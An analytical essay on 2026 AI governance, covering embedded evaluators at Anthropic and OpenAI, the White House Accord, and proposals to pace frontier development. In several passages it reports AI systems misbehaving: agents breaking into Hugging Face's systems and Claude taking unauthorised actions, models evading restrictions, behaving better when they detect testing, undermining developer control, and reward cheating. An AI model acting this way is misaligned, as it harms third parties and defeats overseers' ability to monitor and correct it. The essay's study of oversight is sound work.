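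The danger also depends on the company's own procedures. A tester may find that a model sometimes tries to get around its restrictions, but the tester can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model, or how the company responds when they raise an alarm.

Models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better than usual. An evaluator inside the company can read records of a model's training and everyday work, where the model has fewer cues that it is being tested.

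Apollo Research cited the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion. But Anthropic had already conceded a similar point about its own pre-release checks.

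METR had already tried an arrangement in between for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The main weakness of this method is that the evaluator depends on what the company thinks to provide, whereas someone who works there can come across a problem that nobody thought to mention.

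### Two pledges in one day

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on limiting the speed of AI progress. In it he proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

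*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. OpenAI responded within hours, whereas it had taken three months to follow Anthropic with a scaling policy. But Altman only had to post a message, which takes less work than writing a scaling policy.

Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

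Anthropic is also paying Accenture, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Its reservation is sensible, because developers that choose and pay their own evaluators are in much the same position as New York's drivers choosing a garage for an emissions test. If several evaluation companies compete for contracts from a few developers, the strict ones may lose business.

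### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including audits by the companies' own staff and by outsiders, and scrutiny by their boards. The commitments are voluntary, though the White House was considering making them binding. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

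Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since the companies did agree to outside audits, but they promised less than Amodei and Altman had. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could probably satisfy that by hiring an audit firm to review its documents for a few weeks, without giving the auditors access to a training run.

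On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that all six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start as much as a month before the standards they might audit against are settled. They could use that time to learn how each company works, but a company could also use it to agree on an undemanding audit.

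Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have all signed the Accord and accepted these deadlines. At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta endorsed the layers of auditing and said the public needed to trust the technology. But none of the four appears to have announced an embedded evaluator by early December. Anthropic's example may have influenced the Accord, which came 17 days after Amodei's essay, but there is no direct evidence of this. Pressure from the White House is by far the simplest explanation for the four companies' promised audits.

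### METR's six staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR access like that of its own employees. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

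Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the restriction exists because some of what the company knows could help people with bad intentions, and some of it, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead of publishing this information, Anthropic lets evaluators see it and report their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can share. Anthropic added that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

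Gyges had argued a month earlier that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it, and employs people who are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff.

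METR's record is better than that suggests. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but said publicly that the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff, which asked coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR would hardly have published these criticisms if it were afraid to offend Anthropic.

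Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. METR can only publish its findings, and only for as long as Anthropic gives it access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have given an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release.

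### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR published its first assessment as an embedded evaluator on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question METR thought Anthropic had neglected in February. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment showed Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. This finding raised fears that leading companies were getting close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation.

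Readers could see METR's main conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

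The missing evidence matters more than usual because it was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers who can't see the evidence therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, whereas an honest summary would be nearly enough if the evidence were clear. This makes Gyges's questions about METR's independence more important.

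Anthropic had a reasonable safety argument for the redactions. Suppose a new way of using AI agents had doubled the speed of its experiments. If Anthropic published evidence of this, the public would learn that AI progress was accelerating, but every other developer would also learn what to try next. If they all tried it, the acceleration would get worse. But Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to hide the same evidence, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. A developer without close rivals could have published far more of the evidence, because nobody else could have used it quickly.

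The race-to-the-top argument depends on openness, but it tends to leave out that competition gives a developer a reason to hide some of the most useful information. That reason gets stronger as rivals get closer. The problem is probably worst for research into AI that improves AI, where the same information is often both evidence of danger and useful technical advice. It should be milder for biology filters, since a developer can usually describe how often a filter fails without helping a rival train a better model.

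Companies sometimes publish sensitive information anyway. On 22 November, OpenAI released figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on how well its successive base models had predicted unseen text. Mowshowitz called the release "an excellent sign". METR used the figures to calculate that prediction errors had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. The figures showed how fast OpenAI was improving but presumably revealed much less about its methods, which may be why it was willing to release them.

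A government regulator could read the redacted evidence without sharing it with competitors, much as bank supervisors keep most of what they see confidential. Until a regulator has the power to see that evidence, METR's summary is the best outsiders will get.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company had signed agreements with four organisations, each with a separate task.

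Apollo Research has the longest assignment whose terms are public. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke models into trying to do so, whether any models have tried while OpenAI itself was using them, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

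METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can choose what to investigate in that run and can examine earlier versions of the model, training records and alerts from OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. It will have access to a handful of models for six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce can ask for more access and will report any requests that OpenAI refuses. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because access to such models is one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete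 report.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for those researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

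| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" for six METR staff, with company equipment and desks | Selected models, records and staff, which vary by assessor |
| Scope | Ongoing access to check safety practices, incidents, training and models | Agreed questions, with six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its assessments and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions | Apollo Research and Transluce publish reports, but Transluce can't cover internal-only models |
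| Redactions | Any non-public information, though METR can say whether this affected its findings | Confidential information, though Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how this affected their conclusions |
| Funding | Anthropic pays Accenture | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing and equipment |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should own no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it for money | Assessors disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |

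Neither company lets evaluators publish everything they see. The companies differ mainly in what they let evaluators examine. METR, which works with both, has broad access at Anthropic and can follow a problem from one part of the company to another. At OpenAI, for now, it has access to one training run, though a very important one, and a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring system.

### Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms

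Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's programme, praised its choice of assessors and noted that it was voluntary. But he argued that it did not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. Transluce likewise writes that its own arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz was also struck that OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He hoped that the pilot would lead to the full version.

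The restrictions on talking to staff are especially important. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to speak to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. That would discourage employees who want to complain about a manager, who are often an outside inspector's best source.

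Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and if the company refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. But it gives OpenAI considerable control over findings that rest only on what people remember.

Tomek Korbak made the most pointed criticism, calling Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety employees the company fired that autumn. All three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from embedded evaluation. Korbak may have a grievance over his dismissal, but the published terms support his reading.

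OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start small, but Anthropic faced the same conditions a month earlier and gave METR much broader access.

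OpenAI has nevertheless loosened its restrictions on what outside testers can publish considerably in a year. Under the contract terms quoted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers needed the company's written approval before publishing anything, and the company treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. Apollo Research's new agreement does not let OpenAI demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

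### How much rivalry contributed

Altman probably made his promise mainly because of rivalry with Anthropic. He made it in direct response to Anthropic's, before the White House Accord existed. The Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI a reason to reassure people, but OpenAI had disclosed the attack seven weeks earlier and does not appear to have offered employee-like access until Anthropic did.

The government had more influence on what followed. OpenAI tied its November agreements to the Accord, and their terms fit the Accord's modest requirements much better than they fit Altman's promise. But the narrowing had started before the Accord was signed, so the Accord doesn't fully explain it. On 22 September, a week before the signing, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes an arrangement in which several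 assessors would each cover a different area based on their expertise, and companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. These principles are not unreasonable, but they describe specialist contracts more than a team with an employee's freedom to look around.

Competition therefore led OpenAI to match Anthropic's words within a day, but nearly three months later OpenAI had still not matched its practice. Few people outside the field will compare the terms of two access agreements. Anthropic's experience may also discourage the remaining companies from giving as much access, because it gave METR the most and was then the subject of a report that led to calls for regulation. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX can meet the 31 December deadline with a much less thorough audit.

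## Attempts to slow down together, and the charge that leading speeds up the race

Embedded evaluators can report how fast a company is moving, but they can't slow its rivals. By the summer of 2026, many employees of the leading developers wanted a way for all the developers to slow down together, which they called pacing. Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to do this that autumn, while critics argued that Anthropic's strategy was part of the problem. They reasoned that if a careful company has to stay in the lead for its good example to have more influence, it pushes everyone else to go faster.

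### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported. On 28 July, employees of several companies asked for less in their statement "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked Washington to back work with other countries on ways "to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

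*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) saved a copy of the list that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of all the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. Google is far larger than Anthropic, so presumably a much smaller share of its staff signed. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

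The signatories agreed that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues worried most about this problem because a good example can't solve it. By signing, more than 500 Anthropic employees in effect conceded that the race to the top could not control the speed of the race.

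The signatories agreed on little else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Its request also doesn't specify how to measure speed, how much danger would justify slowing down, or who would decide, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

### Amodei's September essay

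Amodei's essay of 12 September went further. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei still thought a well-known 2023 call for a pause had been premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. His view had since changed because AI systems were now helping to build their successors across the industry, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

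Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. He also wanted a waiver from US antitrust law, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Competitors may break that law by agreeing to produce less, even if their motive is safety.

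Altman supported pacing and said it would have a downside, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In an essay, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. By mid-September, the two companies had publicly agreed that everyone should be ready to slow down, but neither had suggested how much.

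### OpenAI's limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI offered a way to measure progress on 22 November. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen. For a single piece of text, it is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 60% has a loss of 0.51. Averaged over many predictions, this is also called log-perplexity.

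In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers adopt common limits. Each developer would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until the developer's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. The limit would then drop to the next level. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

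Such a limit could constrain developers very soon. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

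A developer can read the measure before reinforcement learning starts, and it remains informative even when models get every question right, which ordinary tests do not. But Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

One problem is that a limit on loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more capable o3.

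Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing how they finish a training run. Customers wouldn't complain, because they don't choose a model for its low loss. By contrast, a developer that wanted to look worse on tests of finished models would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misaligned behaviour was rarer in the models with stronger pretraining, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising when it was being tested. He also acknowledged that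 models with stronger pretraining are harder to monitor because they can do more reasoning without writing it down.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, found further problems with Pachocki's proposal. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss, because it would give that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this way of evading the limit but might miss subtler ones. Developers could also keep inventing better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once somebody lifted or broke the limit. The proposal also doesn't say who would enforce it. Larsen and colleagues still thought an imperfect standard was worth having because developers could improve it later, and they wanted it to cover research into training methods too.

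### Anthropic's waiting periods and its delay

On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay on pacing, with an outline for legislation. He was most concerned about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without people intervening or understanding what the models are doing. To prevent this, he proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially.

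Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. As quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), the commitment doesn't restrict safety research.

A fixed wait slows a fast process proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose a developer needs 60 days with a new model to build the next. Waiting 14 days first makes the cycle 74 days, about 23% longer. If AI later cuts the 60 days to 10, the same wait makes the cycle 24 days, more than twice as long. The wait therefore has the most effect when AI is improving itself fastest, which is also when people have the least time to check what it is doing. But the developer can keep using its previous model during the wait, so the real delay would be smaller.

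Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model. In the model, the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, and a 14-day wait throughout would delay it by about two weeks. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain. He welcomed the idea but wanted a longer wait, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

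Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the quality of the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (reprinted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

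In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Amodei was describing the effect on Anthropic's place in the race, so the two assessments don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the company can use whatever it discovers in the delayed run. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic made the same point about OpenAI's proposal when it warned that developers held back by a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train.

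OpenAI responded within hours with a post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, that called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. In Reece's reading, Amodei worries mainly about how fast AI advances, and OpenAI about how far ahead of people it gets. A waiting period only slows progress, while OpenAI's principle could stop it if the safeguards never became good enough.

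### Which company each proposal would favour

Zarkesh, the former Anthropic team leader, expects every company's preferences to partly reflect its commercial interests, and suggests that OpenAI may think a limit on loss would suit it.

| Proposal | What would stop | What could continue | Who would probably gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, Anthropic only | Using its newest model to make later ones more capable | Safety research and work with older models | Anthropic's rivals |
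| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks, Anthropic only | Pretraining its next model | Other research, including on training methods | Anthropic's rivals |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | The same use of new models at every frontier developer | Sales, and work with older models | Developers that rely least on their newest models for research |
| Shared limit on pretraining loss | Training any model below the agreed loss | Reinforcement learning, and research on training methods unless the limit covers it | Developers that are strong in reinforcement learning or behind in pretraining |

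The legal wait would probably set Anthropic back, because it uses Claude heavily in its own research. But the company could keep selling its models, which matters when it has so much revenue to protect. The limit on loss fits OpenAI's history fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. The limit would suit Anthropic badly if it prevented the company's next model, due to start pretraining in January, from reaching a lower loss than the company has already achieved.

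All this is partly guesswork because OpenAI and Anthropic measured their losses on different data. OpenAI used its own code, so its latest figure, 0.732, can't be compared with the 0.225 Anthropic reported for its best unreleased model. A shared test would show which company was ahead, and the leader would then reach any common limit first. Larsen and colleagues think a neutral organisation could create such a test fairly easily.

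Kaplan wants to combine several measures instead, using loss as an early warning alongside tests of finished models and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. The combination would be harder to cheat but also harder to agree on, since each company would have more chances to argue for the measure that suits it.

### The argument that leading speeds up the race

Critics who say Anthropic's strategy speeds up the race accept most of what Amodei says about influence. A company at the front has its pick of recruits, its practices get more attention, and rivals have more reason to copy them. But they argue that to stay at the front, the company must release strong models often and spend heavily on the next ones, and that its rivals respond by doing the same. All of them then build models with dangerous abilities sooner, which leaves less time for safety research, regulation or an agreement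 with China.

Whether this makes the strategy harmful depends on which effect is larger. Suppose that without the careful company, dangerous AI would arrive in 30 months and the safety work would take 36, so the work would finish six months too late. If the careful company brings dangerous AI forward to 24 months, its example and research must shorten the safety work by more than six months for the strategy to help. Shortening the work to 28 months would reduce the delay to four months, but shortening it only to 32 would increase the delay to eight.

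Zarkesh came to believe that this calculation counts against Anthropic. In his letter, he argues that the company sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers better models to distil, and pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to regard pushing ahead as desirable. He thinks each step can seem reasonable to people who trust themselves more than their competitors, because they can justify almost any sacrifice of safety as protecting the company's influence.

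He gives no estimate of how much time was lost, and he credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including its evaluators and the pretraining delay. His more original point is that Anthropic's reason for leading, that nobody else can be trusted to lead, gives its staff an incentive to think badly of their rivals. The more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing against it. Yet developers can't slow down together without some trust, since even outside evaluators will face ambiguous cases.

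Zarkesh called OpenAI's publication of its losses "a true olive branch" and worried that Anthropic would find perfectly reasonable arguments against any shared limit. Kaplan's reply partly confirmed this worry. He made three reasonable arguments against OpenAI's measure, but he also praised the disclosure and responded with Anthropic's own figures.

Mowshowitz argues more simply that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws other companies into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current safety practices are nowhere near good enough. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second or joint first place.

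The best defence against the charge that leading speeds up the race is that the race would have happened anyway. Anthropic held back its first model in 2022, and OpenAI still started the race. This supports the view that one company can't prevent a race by staying out, but it is weak evidence of how fast the race would have been with one fewer company at the front.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

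In October 2026, in an exchange summarised by Mowshowitz, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin asked what sort of company Anthropic was and listed nine actions that seemed to contradict its warnings. Four concerned speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, $500 billion of computing deals, heavy use of computing power to accelerate AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

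Two more criticisms concerned weaker rules: the end of the pause commitment, and a compliance framework with no binding terms on how the company uses its models internally. Calvin also criticised a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's unauthorised hacking on a misconfiguration, a claim Anthropic later walked back. He also objected to a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

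The remaining item on Calvin's list was the remark "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House Accord. Calvin attributes it to Anthropic without naming the speaker. Taken literally, it would justify almost any acceleration, because a company that slipped to second would have lost its purpose. Amodei has published a weaker view, that a company behind the leader still has some influence.

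Amodei replied at length. He described the four items on speed as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He took responsibility for the other three, including the remark about second place, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled them better. He then offered nine decisions of his own that he said had hurt the company commercially:

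- helping to pass SB 53 in California when regulation was unpopular
- strict biology filters
- delaying Mythos
- publishing a policy essay on the rapid growth of AI
- the dispute with the Pentagon
- supporting export controls
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- publishing long reports on its models and their risks
- contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

The nine sacrifices are a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic never gives up money for safety, but a much weaker answer to the charge that it speeds up the race. Only one of them, the Mythos delay, held back an Anthropic model, and staff kept using that model internally. Export controls may slow Chinese developers, but not Anthropic. A company could make all nine sacrifices and still make dangerous AI arrive sooner by leading the race. Amodei wrote that many of the things Calvin criticised were consequences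 of the company's basic strategy, which is close to what the critics say.

By November he was more direct, writing that there was "a real tension" between the need to lead and the acceleration it causes, and that Anthropic had surely navigated it imperfectly. But he did not try to estimate how much the company had sped up the field. Without that estimate, his claim that Anthropic has reduced the overall risk remains a judgement that well-informed people can dispute.

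### Do the proposals protect the leading companies?

Other critics think the companies want to slow down because they are already ahead. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) accused Anthropic of using public alarm to get a kind of federal charter, and OpenAI of seeking a freeze before it ran out of money. On this view, neither company wants to compete with Google, open-weight models or China until the government protects its position.

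Limits can help established companies. If every developer has to stop at the same level of ability, newcomers can match the leaders' technology but not surpass it, and the leaders keep their customers and computing power. Anthropic's conduct also gives the suspicion some basis. Its draft bill would have replaced stronger state laws, and it has called for a crackdown on distillation, one of the cheaper ways for a rival to catch up. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic was conspicuously absent from an industry letter defending open-weight models that summer.

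Anthropic replied to that letter that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that its concerns were authoritarian governments and misuse. Amodei's November essay also weakens the charge, because the policies he supports are the opposite of what a company seeking a protected monopoly would normally ask for. He now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he argues that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

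OpenAI's best answer is probably that it disclosed closely guarded figures with no promise that anyone else would do the same. Its post with Altman's principles was less reassuring. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes its statement that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI" and finds it absurd alongside Altman's concern about the pace of progress.

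The design of a rule matters more than the motives of the company proposing it. A waiting period that applies only to frontier models delays the leaders without affecting small developers. A licence that requires a large compliance department would hold back small developers instead. Since June, Anthropic has asked for laws to cover large developers' models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less computation than the current threshold, so the change would cover more of its own models as well as its competitors'.

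### Evidence of acceleration and restraint

Releases have become much more frequent. Anthropic's loss chart includes three versions of Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025, about one every four months, and five released models between April and September 2026, about one every five or six weeks. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* puts the interval between releases across the whole frontier at roughly four to six weeks. But companies can divide the same progress into smaller steps, so more frequent releases are only weak evidence of faster progress.

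The figures on loss are better evidence, and they show that OpenAI's pretraining sped up sharply from February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI must have begun the work even earlier, so Mythos can't have started the acceleration, although competition from earlier Claude models may have contributed. Progress on tests of finished models did not speed up as much as progress on loss, which is another reason not to rely on either measure alone. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much of model development AI does and whether monitoring is improving.

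Spending also points towards acceleration. Kaplan says that the computing power used in a training run is no longer a good guide to a model's ability, but that computing is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some of Anthropic's $500 billion will serve customers, but a company with that much capacity on order is plainly not planning for a long slowdown. But after the summer's incidents, Anthropic moved its pretraining researchers to safeguard and security work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work.

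Anthropic announced its pretraining delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), even though investors might have been expected to discourage such restraint. When OpenAI put its largest training run on hold in August, Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thought that a listed company doing the same would have faced a strong reaction from the stock market.

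Rivals have been much quicker to match disclosures than delays. Anthropic published its losses 12 days after OpenAI did. Only a month earlier, it had redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report on its research. Calvin suspected that the redacted evidence included similar figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to reveal figures it had recently kept secret. This is one of the clearest cases of a race to the top in 2026, and OpenAI led it. People then called on Google to publish its figures too.

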